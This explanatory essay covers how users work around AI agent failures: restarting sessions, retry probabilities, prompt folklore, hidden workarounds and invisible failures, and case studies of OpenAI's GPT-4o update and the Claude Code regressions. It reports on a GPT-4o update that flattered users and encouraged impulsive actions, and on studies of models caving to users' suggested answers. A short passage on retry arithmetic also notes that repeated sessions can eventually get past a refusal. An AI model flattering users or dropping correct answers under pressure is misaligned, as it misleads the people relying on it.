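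The benefit of restarting depends on when the user does it. Before the change, 69% of the 1,924 conversations ended in a right answer. Clearing the replies every time would raise this to 75%, and clearing them only after a failure would raise it to 85%, but only for a user who could identify every failure. Some of the rescues may be due to luck, since the model got a second try. The researchers checked this on 40 selected conversations with one small model, Qwen3-14B, and found that clearing the replies helped much more than running the last answer again. They did not run this check on the other four models.

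Clearing the earlier replies raised scores by 0.22 for tool calls. It lowered them by 0.13 for code, probably because an earlier reply often contains a draft program that the model can build on. The tool-call result is encouraging for users of agents, since agents depend on tool calls. But the test measured single answers, and an agent halfway through a long job may have learned things about the files that it would have to find out again if its replies were cleared.

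It is also hard to remove only the harmful part. Li and colleagues took 237 conversations that had gone badly and cleared one reply at a time. In 64% of them, at least one edit improved the result, but most edits changed nothing and about one in ten made the result worse. The harmful replies were not reliably the most recent ones, so users can't expect to fix a session by going back one step.

What a user carries into a new session therefore matters. Much of the old conversation can be left out. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, studied real conversations and found that replacing the model's earlier replies with one-sentence summaries often worked as well as keeping them in full, and that 36.4% of users' messages could stand alone. But a summary can preserve a mistake. If Ruth asks the agent to summarise a session in which it decided that matching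 invoice numbers mean duplicates, the summary may list this as a fact. The safest material to carry over is what the user asked for and any finished work that somebody has checked.

A mistake can also persist in the files. If the agent has already merged two suppliers' folders, it will find them merged in the new session and may assume they belong together, so Ruth should restore her copy before she starts again.

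### Lost, or misunderstood?

*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains these failures differently, arguing that models can still do the tasks but misread what the user means. People express themselves in fragments, and a model fills the gaps with what a typical user would want. On this account, guessing early is a reasonable result of training models to be helpful. The simulated user in Laban's test makes the problem worse by adding details without objecting to wrong assumptions, which the model may take as approval.

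Their remedy is a second model that reads the conversation and rewrites it as one complete request, which the first model then answers. The second model follows rules drawn from earlier pairs of failed and successful attempts. One rule is to collect the details the user gave and ignore the first model's speculation. In their tests on four tasks, GPT-5.2 averaged about 91% with complete instructions and 48.5% with instructions in pieces. Rewriting raised the lower score to 72.6%. For GPT-4o-mini, rewriting raised the average from 53.6% to 73.9%, whereas a plain summary of the conversation raised it only to 54.7%.

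These results show that a good rewrite helps, but not why. The model that answers sees only the rewritten request, so rewriting both clarifies what the user wants and removes the old replies, and either change could explain the improvement. Rewriting recovered only around 60% of the lost accuracy, so some of the loss remains unexplained.

Liu and colleagues go further and argue that larger models or better training cannot solve the problem alone, because the conversation lacks information about what the user wants. That is true when the user never says what they want, but in Laban's test the model has every detail by the last message. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports that training small open models on their own answers to fully specified requests can largely close the gap on Laban's tasks.

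If the agent has misunderstood, a clearer message in the same session may be enough, and it helps to object to a wrong assumption as soon as it appears. If the agent's old replies are getting in the way, a new session will help more than a clearer message. Users usually can't tell which problem they have. A complete request in a new session deals with both, which may be why so many people have settled on it.

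### The arithmetic of retrying

Suppose an agent handles a request correctly with probability *p*, and each attempt is independent. The chance that *k* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so a user who can always recognise a right answer gets one within *k* attempts with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. If *p* is 0.6, making three attempts instead of one raises that probability from 60% to 93.6%.

Few people recognise every wrong answer. Suppose each attempt is right with probability *p*, and the user accepts every right answer, accepts any given wrong answer with probability *a*, and tries again after rejecting one. Each attempt then has probability *p* of producing a right answer that the user accepts, and probability (1 − *p*)*a* of producing a wrong answer that the user accepts. The answer they finally accept is therefore right with probability *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*a*).

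| Share of wrong answers the user accepts | Accepted answer is right, if *p* = 0.6 | Accepted answer is right, if *p* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 30% | 83% | 45% |
| 70% | 68% | 26% |
| 100% | 60% | 20% |

A user who accepts every answer stops after the first attempt, so being able to retry doesn't help them. The benefit comes entirely from rejecting wrong answers, and some users are much worse at this than others. Retrying is also riskier on hard tasks, as the right-hand column shows. If the agent succeeds only one time in five, a user who catches 70% of wrong answers will still end up with a wrong one more than half the time.

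The formulas also assume that every attempt has the same chance of success, which is seldom true. If half of a user's requests succeed 90% of the time and the other half 30% of the time, the average is still 60%, but three attempts succeed in only 83% of cases, because the hard requests often fail all three times. After one failed attempt, the request is probably one of the hard ones, and the chance that the next attempt works falls from 60% to 37.5%. After two failures it is 31%. At some point it makes more sense to change the request, or do the job another way, than to run it again.

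Retrying in the same session is less useful still, since the model reads its failed attempt before making the next one. Users often retry by suggesting an alternative, which can make things worse. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Listening to Me!*, gave 17 models medical questions and then suggested other answers one at a time. Most models ended up less accurate than when they saw all the options together. In another test, models that had rightly rejected the first option received a second suggestion. They switched to it at almost the same rate whether it was right or wrong, and that rate reached 50%. A model's agreement with a user's suggested alternative is therefore very weak evidence that the alternative is right.

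GPT-5.2 was much better at sticking to a right answer than at continuing to reject all the options when none was right. Under repeated suggestions on one set of questions, its accuracy fell by 2.3 points, but its rate of correctly rejecting all the options fell by 29.5 points. *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* found that some models almost completely resisted justified corrections, while others were easily persuaded of anything.

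With agents, every attempt can also do damage. Suppose again that an agent succeeds 60% of the time, and that one in ten of its failures destroys something the user can't restore. A single attempt then has a 4% chance of causing lasting harm. If the user keeps trying until the task succeeds, the chance rises to 6.25%. Retrying is safest when the user can restore everything first, and a bad idea for actions such as sending messages or making payments, which nobody can reliably undo.

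Retries can get past a safeguard in the same way. If an agent refuses a dangerous request nine times out of ten, and a user makes that request in ten new sessions, there is a 65% chance that the agent will comply at least once.

### Does the wording matter?

Rewording a request may add information or only change how it is phrased. Adding missing information clearly helps, as the experiments with split instructions show. Phrasing alone has had a large effect in some older models. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) found that changing only the formatting of prompts, such as spacing and separators, could change the accuracy of Llama 2 13B, a small model, by up to 76 percentage points.

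Stronger models seem less sensitive to rewording. When Laban and colleagues turned instructions into lists, three of the weaker models kept between 86% and 92% of their score, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro kept all of theirs. Rewording an ordinary request to a strong model may therefore add little beyond the benefit of a fresh attempt.

Wording matters more when an agent has to search for information, because the user's words may become the search query. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, tested ten models that answered questions using document search. When the question was split across several messages, answers were 11.7% worse on average and the variation between runs rose by 47%. With some search methods, much of the loss appeared when the researchers rephrased the question but still sent it in one message. If an agent can't find a document,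 it is therefore sensible to try terms the document is likely to contain.

### Politeness, threats, tips and personas

Some folk rules concern tone rather than content. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School tested several of them in a series called the Prompting Science Reports. In the first, *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent* (2025), Meincke, Mollick and colleagues asked models difficult science questions many times. Polite prompts made the answers better on some questions and worse on others, and the researchers could not predict which.

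The third Wharton report, *I'll pay you or I'll kill you* (2025), found that threatening a model or offering it money generally had no significant effect on accuracy, although either could change the results on individual questions. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin had said in May 2025 that models tend to do better when people threaten them, and offering them money was already a popular trick.

Many people also begin a prompt by telling the model it is an expert. The fourth report, *Playing Pretend* (2025), tested this with six models on graduate-level questions in science, engineering and law. Telling a model it was an expert in the subject made no significant difference to accuracy, except with Gemini 2.0 Flash. Telling it that it was a layperson or a small child often lowered accuracy. The report measured only accuracy, so a persona may still help set the tone of a text.

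In a smaller study, *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2025) rewrote 50 multiple-choice questions in five tones and put them to GPT-4o. Accuracy was 80.8% with very polite prompts and 84.8% with very rude ones. That is a difference of two questions out of 50, which is too small to justify a habit of writing rude prompts.

Some rules have become less useful over time. Asking a model to think step by step was standard advice for years. The second Wharton report, *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (2025), found that it still brought modest average gains in models that don't reason by default, but also made their answers more variable. In models that already reason before answering, it brought little benefit and made answers slower. All these tests used models from 2025 or earlier and questions with fixed answers, so they can't rule out effects on how today's agents carry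 out long tasks. But anyone who recommends such a rule should have to show that it helps.

False rules last because they often seem to work. People usually try a new wording after a failure, and the next attempt may succeed whatever they write. If the agent succeeds 60% of the time, a user who adds "please" after three separate failures has a 65% chance of seeing it work at least twice. The user may also have started a new session or added a missing detail at the same time, then credited the politeness. Phrasing can change the answer to a particular question, so many of the stories people share on forums may be true, but they don't help with the next question.

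Personal experience is rarely enough to correct such beliefs. To tell reliably whether a wording raises the success rate from 60% to 65%, a user would need to try each version nearly 1,500 times. In Laban's experiment, giving the whole instruction at once had a far larger effect, which a careful user might notice within a few dozen attempts. A useless "please" is harmless unless someone whose session has gone wrong keeps adjusting the tone instead of starting again with a complete request.

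## How workarounds hide defects from developers

If Ruth starts a new session and the agent sorts the invoices properly, she goes back to paying suppliers and has little reason to tell the developer that the first attempt failed. Researchers described this mechanism in hospitals long before AI agents existed. They could also watch in person as people worked around a fault, which AI developers can rarely do.

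### Nurses who fixed the problem and moved on

Tucker and Edmondson (2003), in *Why Hospitals Don’t Learn from Failures*, observed 26 nurses at nine hospitals for 239 hours and interviewed 12 nurses. They chose eight of the hospitals for their excellent nursing, so poor nursing is unlikely to explain what they found. They recorded 194 failures, of which 28 were errors, meaning tasks that someone did wrongly or needlessly. The other 166 were problems, such as missing medication or broken equipment, that stopped a nurse from doing a task as planned.

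One nurse ran out of clean linen during a night shift and took some from another unit's stock. Tucker and Edmondson call this first-order problem solving, because it gets the task done but doesn't address the cause. Second-order problem solving also does something about the cause, such as telling the department responsible. They counted anything that drew attention to a problem as second-order, but only 7% of the nurses' responses qualified.

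Each fix made sense by itself. The patient got clean sheets, and the nurse spent only a few minutes. But the people who supply the linen learned nothing, so the unit could run out again, and the nurse had taken several extra sets, which could leave the other unit short. Coping with such failures took an average of 33 minutes of an eight-hour shift, which left nurses less time to find the causes. Seven of nine nurses told the researchers they felt gratified when they worked around an obstacle. Most of those interviewed believed their manager expected them to handle daily disruptions alone, and asking for help could look like incompetence.

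Tucker and Edmondson argue that when managers hear of no problems, it is more likely because the managers are absent or unreceptive than because there are none. They suggest that an organisation that wants to learn needs "noisy complainers", who fix the immediate problem and also tell the people responsible.

Skill may make people even less likely to report problems. A 2002 Harvard Gazette account of Tucker's research describes the most experienced nurses as especially deft at solving minor problems, though they rarely addressed the underlying causes. This fits the idea that people have little reason to report a problem they can easily work around. However, all the nurses had worked on their units for more than three years, so the study can't show whether newcomers would have reported more.

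### Workarounds that leave a clean record

The nurse who borrowed linen left no record of the shortage, but other workarounds leave an incorrect record. In *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008) studied software that checks medication at the bedside. A nurse scans the barcodes on the patient's wristband and the medicine, and the software raises an alert if they don't match the patient's orders.

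The researchers worked at five American hospitals between 2003 and 2006. They watched nurses, interviewed staff, sat in on meetings, took part in one hospital's analysis of how the process could fail, and examined a month of software logs from four of the hospitals. They found 15 types of workaround and 31 types of cause, including smudged barcodes, failing batteries and wristbands that patients had chewed.

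The logs did record one kind of workaround on a large scale. A nurse can override the software and record a dose without a confirming scan, but has to give a reason. Nurses did this for 31,772 of 307,698 doses, or 10.3%. The hospitals learned from these entries how often the scan failed and, at least in the nurses' view, why.

Some nurses also attached copies of patients' barcodes to doorframes, carts or their own belt rings, and scanned those instead of the wristbands. The software then records a successful check of the patient's identity, even if the nurse is about to give the medicine to someone else. Koppel and colleagues learned of this from observation, interviews and meetings. Of the first 13 workarounds on their list, the logs helped identify only two, both involving a skipped scan. They concluded that each of their five methods would have missed some of the workarounds if used alone.

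Researchers still relied on watching people. *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals* used disguised observation of nurses in four Dutch hospitals from 2014 to 2016. A later review of qualitative studies, *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, still lists missing or unusable barcodes and inflexible software among the obstacles. The causes of the workarounds evidently persisted, though these studies cover different hospitals and so don't show that anyone ignored the earlier findings.

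### What an AI developer can see

An AI agent's developer has some advantages over a hospital manager. Its logs can contain every word of a conversation and every command the agent ran, although privacy settings and business contracts may limit what staff can read. But users don't work for the developer, attend its meetings or owe it an explanation. The barcode software prompted nurses to give a reason for overriding it, but AI products don't normally prompt users to explain why they opened a new session.

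The traces that users leave depend on how they deal with a fault:

| What the user does | What the logs are likely to contain | How this may look to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the agent about its mistake | The complaint | A failure |
| Rewords the request in the same session | Two similar requests in a row | A failure, or an engaged user |
| Starts a new session | One session that stops and another that ends well | Two finished tasks |
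| Restores or corrects a file by hand | Usually nothing | A success |
| Writes a standing rule that prevents the fault | The rule and a good result | A success |
| Avoids the task | Nothing | Lack of interest in the task |
| Moves to another product | A session that stops, then an inactive account | A finished task, then a lost customer |

Restarts can distort even simple statistics. Suppose Ruth gives an agent 100 tasks and it fails at 30 of them. Each time, she starts a new session without reporting the failure and gets a good result. The logs then contain 130 sessions and no complaints, so a developer who counts complaints will find no failures. Even a developer who recognises every restart will find 30 failures in 130 sessions, or 23%, although the agent failed at 30% of the tasks on the first attempt.

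When users avoid a fault, the agent can even appear to improve. Suppose it sorts files correctly 98% of the time but handles duplicates correctly only 60% of the time. If users ask for both equally often, its success rate is 79%. Once all users learn to handle duplicates themselves, the rate rises to 98%, although nobody has changed the agent. A developer that ranks faults by how often they occur would also give this one lower priority.

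Developers can recover some of this information. They can link the sessions of one account and look for a request that reappears an hour later in different words. Agents also provide more evidence than chatbots do, because a user may stop a run, refuse a command or return the files to an earlier point. But a user may start a new session simply because they have a new task, and may close a conversation because they are satisfied or because they have given up. Developers also have no data on tasks that users never request.

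### Failures without a complaint

*Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) analysed 100,000 English conversations to find out how many failures a developer could detect from users' reactions. The conversations date from April 2023 to May 2024 and come from WildChat, a public collection of transcripts from people who got free access to ChatGPT in exchange for sharing what they wrote.

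A failure is visible if the user reacts to it, for example by correcting the model, showing frustration or restating the request, and invisible if the user gives no sign of having noticed it. Potts and Sudhof found failures in 63% of the conversations. Of the conversations with failures, 79% had only invisible ones, 12% had only visible ones and 9% had both. They conclude that a developer who looks for complaints and corrections will catch 12%. Conversations with both kinds also contain reactions, so 21% is a fairer figure, but the developer would still miss most failures.

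The most common type of invisible failure was what Potts and Sudhof call the walkaway, in which the user stops writing although the problem remains. In another common type, the model gives a plausible answer to a question the user didn't ask, and nobody points this out. In a third, the model confidently states something false and the user accepts it.

A user who walks away may still have noticed the failure. Someone who spots a mistake, closes the conversation and starts again leaves no reaction in the first transcript. Ruth's restart would probably count as an invisible failure followed by a success, and users may have noticed some of the failures in the 79%. In addition, 63% of the conversations contained only one message from the user, so those transcripts couldn't show a later objection. In conversations with several messages, the invisible share fell to 50%.

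The labels also call for some caution because AI models produced them. Three models first tagged each conversation with signals, such as a correction by the user. Claude Opus 4.6 then judged from a summary of these tags whether the conversation had failed and how. GPT-5.4 judged a sample of 10,000 conversations from the same summaries, and the two models agreed on the kind of failure 94% of the time. When they read the conversations directly, that agreement fell to 86%, and their agreement on whether the user had walked away fell from 91% to 49%. The higher agreement shows that the models interpret the summaries similarly, which is weaker evidence that their labels are right.

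Potts and Sudhof also tested whether newer models still fail invisibly by having four of them, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, answer 2,000 requests from single-message conversations. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%. Most of the remaining failures were again invisible, which was almost inevitable because no users were there to object to the new answers. The experiment is therefore good evidence that models now fail less often on such requests, but little evidence of how often today's users notice failures.

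Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development. Programmers can run the code to see if it works, and many know enough to argue with the model. In creative writing, the model was especially likely to miss what the user wanted without either side mentioning it. So AI developers who rely on complaints will learn more about the model's faults in programming tasks than about its faults in other work.

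### Who exposes a failure and who hides it

In *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026), Potts and Sudhof compared failures at different levels of AI fluency. They sampled about 1,000 English WildChat conversations a month from May 2023 to July 2025, about 27,000 in total, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate the user's fluency in each as minimal, low, moderate or high. Two unusual groups of conversations distorted the results. One consisted of variations on a viral image-generation prompt, and the other apparently came from an automated chat service. Removing them left 20,969 conversations.

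Failures appeared in 64% of the high-fluency conversations but only 24% of the minimal-fluency ones. Of those failures, 22.1% were invisible in the high-fluency group and 85.6% in the minimal-fluency group. Multiplying the shares gives the following picture:

| Out of 100 conversations | High fluency | Minimal fluency |
|---|---|---|
| No failure found | 36 | 76 |
| Only visible failures | 38 | 3 |
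| Both visible and invisible failures | 12 | 1 |
| Only invisible failures | 14 | 21 |

(Rounding brings the last column to 101.)

About 14% of high-fluency conversations contained a wholly invisible failure, compared with about 21% of minimal-fluency ones. Fluent users had the lower rate even though they attempted harder tasks, which averaged 3.1 on a five-point difficulty scale against 1.5. But if conversations in which the user caught one failure and missed another are also counted, the high-fluency figure rises to about 26%, while the minimal-fluency figure stays at about 21%. Fluent users object often but still miss many failures in long, difficult conversations.

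A statistical model that controlled for subject, task difficulty and conversation length gave a similar result. Each step up the fluency scale roughly doubled the odds that a failure was visible, but raised the odds of success by only about 12%. Harder tasks made failures less visible, which matters for agents because people are likely to give them long jobs whose results are hard to check.

The link between fluency and visibility is partly circular. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated users as more fluent when they refined requests and questioned answers, and less fluent when they accepted answers passively. A failure counts as visible when the user pushes back. A conversation in which someone objects to a mistake will therefore tend to score higher on both measures, whatever the person knows about AI. Testing people's fluency before they used the chatbot would avoid this problem.

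The ratings also apply to conversations rather than people, so someone who restarts a conversation early can look less fluent than someone who argues with the model, as with Anthropic's index. The models in the sample range from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1 mini, all well behind those people use now, and the users were chatting rather than supervising agents.

Even so, the study suggests that experts don't always hide defects. Within a conversation, fluent users tend to expose defects by objecting to them, while novices hide them by accepting what they get. Outside the conversation, the pattern is probably different. Regular users of agents report restarting sessions, keeping backups and avoiding certain tasks, which leaves little or no trace in a transcript. The same person can therefore expose one fault by objecting and hide the next by restarting, depending on which seems quicker.

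The complaint rate also depends on the mix of users. The share of minimal-fluency conversations grew over the two years the study covers. Judging by the table, users reacted to a failure in about half of high-fluency conversations but in only about 4% of minimal-fluency ones. The complaint rate for a product that attracts many beginners could therefore fall even if the model stayed the same.

### Experts as a source of bug reports

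Many developers would deny that experienced users hide faults, because those users send them their most useful bug reports. An expert is more likely to recognise a fault, find its trigger and describe it so that an engineer can reproduce it. A novice may only be able to report that the agent did something strange.

Both views can be right. Suppose a group of users like Ruth and a group like Daniel each meet 1,000 faults. With the invented detection rates from the invoice example, Ruth's group notices 800 and Daniel's group 300. If both groups report 7% of the faults they notice, roughly as often as the nurses drew attention to a problem, the developer receives 56 reports from Ruth's group and 21 from Daniel's. Ruth's group supplies most of the reports but leaves 744 of the faults it noticed unreported. Its members also repair most of the damage, so the developer doesn't learn of those faults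 from the harm either. Daniel's group overlooks 700 faults, some of which may be discovered later, for example when a supplier asks about an unpaid bill.

Workarounds can also make an expert's reports harder to use. After months of adding rules to an instruction file, a user is no longer running the same product as everyone else. Developers may be unable to reproduce a fault that appears with those rules, and the rules may suppress a fault that everyone else encounters.

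So experts' reports help only if the experts send them and the developer acts on them. OpenAI and Anthropic have each explained how a fault got past their checks, and these two cases show how either step can go wrong.

### OpenAI's sycophantic update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. As well as flattering users, the updated model reinforced their doubts and anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company missed the problem before release.

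OpenAI's automated tests of the model had generally looked good. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which compares the behaviour of a small group given the new version with everyone else's. But some of the in-house experts who try out each model by hand had said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They had not identified sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had no pre-release test that tracked sycophancy. It had to weigh good test results against the experts' vague warning, and it decided to launch the update.

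Willison (2025), commenting on the account, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust the automated tests and the A/B test over the experts' judgement. OpenAI came to a similar view and promised to use such judgements to block future launches, even when the A/B tests look good. It also planned an early trial phase for users who want to give direct feedback.

The experts in this case noticed something through tacit knowledge but could not fully explain it, which made it harder for them to argue against the test results. Ordinary users, not the experts, made the defect harder to see, because people who enjoy flattery have no reason to complain about it. OpenAI had also used these users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training, which it thinks probably made the model more agreeable.

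In its account, OpenAI doesn't say how often expert testers have similar doubts about updates that turn out to be fine, so it's hard to judge whether the company should have listened this time. If testers have doubts about most updates, blocking a launch each time would delay many good updates and catch few real problems. The testers were experienced model designers whose job included looking for faults. Customers with the same suspicion might simply have told ChatGPT to stop flattering them instead of reporting the problem.

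### Six weeks of complaints about Claude Code

In spring 2026, users of Claude Code complained for weeks that it had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April, traced the complaints to three changes:

- From 4 March to 7 April, Claude Code by default put less effort into reasoning before it answered. Anthropic had made this change to reduce long delays.
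- From 26 March to 10 April, a bug affected sessions that a user had left idle for more than an hour and then resumed. Claude kept discarding its earlier reasoning, so it became forgetful, repeated itself and made odd choices of tools.
- From 16 to 20 April, an instruction to keep messages short made its programming worse.

Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first could not easily distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback. The changes affected different users at different times, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes symptoms that varied widely with when people used the product and which features they relied on. Neither Anthropic's tests nor its employees' use of Claude Code initially reproduced the faults.

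Anthropic's employees did not always use the same product as its customers. An internal experiment made the idle-session bug harder to reproduce, and an unrelated display change suppressed it in most command-line sessions. Human and automated code reviews also missed the bug, as did several kinds of test. Anthropic has since promised that more of its staff will use the exact public version.

Meanwhile, some customers were working around the problem themselves. In *Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with the Feb updates*, a discussion on the programmers' forum Hacker News, StanAngeloff described adding more and more rules to instruction files since about mid-March. This user went online to see if others had the same problem only when the files were "exploding". LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) similarly reports that users assumed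 the problem was their own. People who blame themselves will adjust their prompts before they think of filing a report, just as the nurses dealt with shortages before they thought of calling the supplier.

The idle-session bug also shows how a good habit can hide a fault. Once the bug had started, it lasted for the rest of the session, so starting a new session would have ended it. It would often have affected users who returned to the previous day's session, but seldom those who began every task in a new one. If experienced users restart more than others, they were less likely to encounter the bug and so less able to report it. Anthropic has not published figures on who encountered the bug, so this remains a guess.

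Users could also work around the lower default reasoning effort by raising the setting themselves. Anthropic tried to make this option more obvious, but most users kept the default. A user who knew about the setting could fix the problem in seconds without reporting it, while everyone else kept the weaker version. However, enough people complained that Anthropic reversed the change after about five weeks.

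Those complaints are good evidence for the value of expert reports. Anthropic credits the people who used its feedback command or posted "specific, reproducible examples online" with allowing it to find and fix the faults. Some protests are less useful. Fortune (2026) reported that several heavy users had cancelled their subscriptions and that a senior AI executive at the chip maker AMD had called Claude Code "unusable for complex engineering tasks". A cancellation can alert a company to a problem, but it doesn't help an engineer find a bug in how the product handles idle sessions.

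Better checks might have found some of the faults without help from users. Anthropic asked its models to review the code changes behind the faults. Claude Opus 4.7 found the idle-session bug when it had access to all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 did not. A broader set of tests showed that the instruction to keep messages short reduced performance by 3%. Anthropic ran both checks after the complaints, when it already knew something was wrong.

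OpenAI's and Anthropic's faults were also unusually easy to notice, because they made a familiar product worse. Long-time users could compare it with the version they had used a few weeks earlier, whereas someone who first tried Claude Code in late March may have thought it was always forgetful. Users can't make that comparison when a defect has been there from the beginning, and they may come to see the workaround as part of using the product. For instance, developers could not tell from the Cursor users' advice to restart often how much accuracy fell in a long conversation.

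## How much experience changes what users get

The people who complained about Claude Code in spring 2026 could compare it with an earlier version. Experience may also help people get more from an agent that is working normally, because they know its faults or know the subject well enough to spot a wrong result. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 estimate how much tenure, domain expertise or AI fluency helps. They mostly record whether a task succeeded, and none counts deleted files or other lasting damage, so they are only indirect evidence about safety.

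### Six months on the product

For its March 2026 Economic Index, Anthropic sampled one million conversations from a week in February, from both Claude.ai, its consumer website, and its API, which developers use to build Claude into their own products. Users who had signed up at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely than newer ones to have a successful conversation.

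Part of this gap could arise because the two groups bring different tasks. The longest-standing users' requests included AI research, start-up fundraising and manuscript revision, while the newest users tended to ask for haikus, sports scores or party food. Anthropic therefore compared high-tenure and newer users within the same narrow type of task, such as the financial analysis of a specific company. The gap fell to about 3 points, but it should have disappeared if high-tenure users did better only because they chose easier tasks. The gap was about 4 points when Anthropic also controlled for the model, the country and the purpose of the conversation.

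These controls also remove the effect of some skills that experience may bring. A user who has learned not to give Claude unsuitable tasks gets better results overall, but a comparison within tasks doesn't measure that improvement. The same applies to choosing a model. Paying users picked Opus, Anthropic's strongest class of model at the time, for 55% of computing and mathematical tasks but only 45% of educational ones, which suggests that some of them choose a model to suit the task. Some of the drop from 5 points to 3 may therefore be a real benefit of experience.

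The larger problem is survivorship bias, because people who had poor results may have left Claude before Anthropic collected its data. Suppose half of all new users succeed in 75% of their conversations and the other half in 55%, for an average of 65%, and nobody improves. If 70% of the first half and 30% of the second are still using Claude six months later, the remaining users will average 69%, 4 points higher than new users.

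Anthropic acknowledges this problem and the possibility that early adopters are more technical. It argues that its controls rule out simple versions of these explanations, such as long-time users bringing different tasks. But two people who make the same request to the same model in the same country can still differ in education or patience. Following the same people from their first day would be a better test. Anthropic expects to separate these effects more clearly over time.

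The 4-point gap could be too small or too large because of how success was measured. Anthropic introduced the measure in its January 2026 index, for which it had Claude answer specific questions about anonymised transcripts. If high-tenure users object to mistakes more often, as Potts and Sudhof found for fluent users, Claude will find more of their failures, and the true gap could be larger. But if they also state their goals more clearly or confirm when something works, Claude will find more of their successes too, which would inflate the measured gap.

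Newer data have not settled the matter. Anthropic addressed other questions in its June 2026 index, but noted that its most recent users bring tasks that pay less in the labour market. The newcomers of 2026 therefore differ from the early adopters, which makes it harder to assume that the early adopters started out like them. In *We still don’t know how people are really using AI*, Guo also quotes Stanford researcher Anka Reuel, who objects that no independent source can corroborate the data AI companies release. In spring 2026 Anthropic let three outside institutions design and run their own studies of Claude usage, although the data and the analysis tool still belong to Anthropic.

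### Knowing the subject

The largest study of domain expertise, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), is about agents rather than chat. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people from October 2025 to April 2026. All the sessions were interactive, with a person giving instructions along the way.

Claude read each transcript and rated the user's expertise on a five-point scale from novice to expert. The rating is specific to the task, so the same person can be an expert in one session and a novice in the next. In Anthropic's example, an accountant who has never used the programming language Python counts as an expert because they know exactly which rules a reconciliation script must enforce and notice the case it gets wrong at the end of the month. A senior engineer asking a first question about Rust, another programming language,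 counts as a beginner.

Claude also judged whether the user had achieved their goal. A session was a verified success if Claude judged it successful and the transcript contained firm evidence, such as passing tests, saved code changes or the user's explicit confirmation. A session was troubled if there was firm evidence of a problem, such as an error, a failed test, repeated attempts or a frustrated user. Troubled sessions that failed without producing any code counted as abandoned.

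| Outcome | Novices | More expert users |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success, all sessions | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| At least partial success, all sessions | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success after trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| At least partial success after trouble | 60% | 80–81% (intermediate and above) |
| Abandoned after trouble | 19% | 5–7% (everyone above novice) |

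Anthropic adjusted these figures to compare sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, month and subject, by people in the same broad occupational group. Most of the benefit comes from moving from novice to intermediate, and further expertise adds little. The second row also implies that novices' sessions failed completely 23% of the time, compared with 8–9% for users rated intermediate or above. A working knowledge of the subject may be enough to avoid most of novices' extra failures.

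However, the expertise rating is partly circular. Claude based it on how precise the user's instructions were, which checks the user requested, and whether the user corrected Claude more often than Claude corrected the user. Suppose Ruth asks Claude Code to run a set of tests after every change. Her request raises her expertise rating, and the passing tests then count as evidence of a verified success. A colleague who knows just as much but checks the results privately could get a lower rating and no verified success.

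The figures for partial success avoid some of this problem because partial success doesn't require firm evidence, and they still differ by 14 or 15 points. But Claude judged both expertise and success from the same transcript. A smooth session may have made the user look more expert, so success may have raised the expertise rating as well as resulting from expertise. A short test of subject knowledge before the session would have prevented this.

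The results for troubled sessions are the closest thing here to a measure of repair, but they may be biased in either direction. Troubled sessions at the top of the expertise scale had about twice the estimated value of those at the bottom, which suggests that experts were stuck on harder problems. If Anthropic's adjustments don't fully account for this, the figures understate how much better experts are at recovering. But a novice who overlooks a mild fault won't complain or try again, so the session may not count as troubled. Novices' troubled sessions would then include a larger share of serious faults, which would exaggerate the experts' advantage.

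Experts also had more to check. A typical prompt in an expert's session set off 12 actions and about 3,200 words of output, compared with five actions and about 600 words for a novice. Much of this difference reflects the kind of work experts do. After adjusting for the type of work and other factors, Anthropic found 9% more actions for each step up the scale, or about 41% more for an expert than for a novice. If each action has some chance of going wrong, the extra risk offsets part of the benefit of expertise.

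### Why a programming background matters less

Software engineers did only slightly better with a programming agent than people in other occupations. In sessions that produced code, people in software-related occupations reached verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%. For partial success, the figures were 89% and 88%. Each of the ten largest occupational groups came within seven points of the software group, and managers did slightly better than the software group. Anthropic suggests that managing people may be good practice for directing an agent, but also that managers may be more likely to confirm that they got what they asked for, which counts as evidence of success.

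These small gaps are compatible with the large ones in the table because occupation is a poor guide to how well someone knows a particular task. The accountant with the reconciliation script is outside the software group but knows more about the task than most engineers. People probably also bring Claude Code problems from their own field, so the result doesn't show that anyone can direct an agent through any technical task. Anthropic could infer an occupation in only about 70% of sessions.

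The comparison between occupations also reveals little about faults that never show up in a session. A manager can confirm that a customer database works without knowing that anyone on the internet can read it, and Claude would have good reason to count the session as a success. An engineer might have noticed that the database was open, but the comparison would not reflect that.

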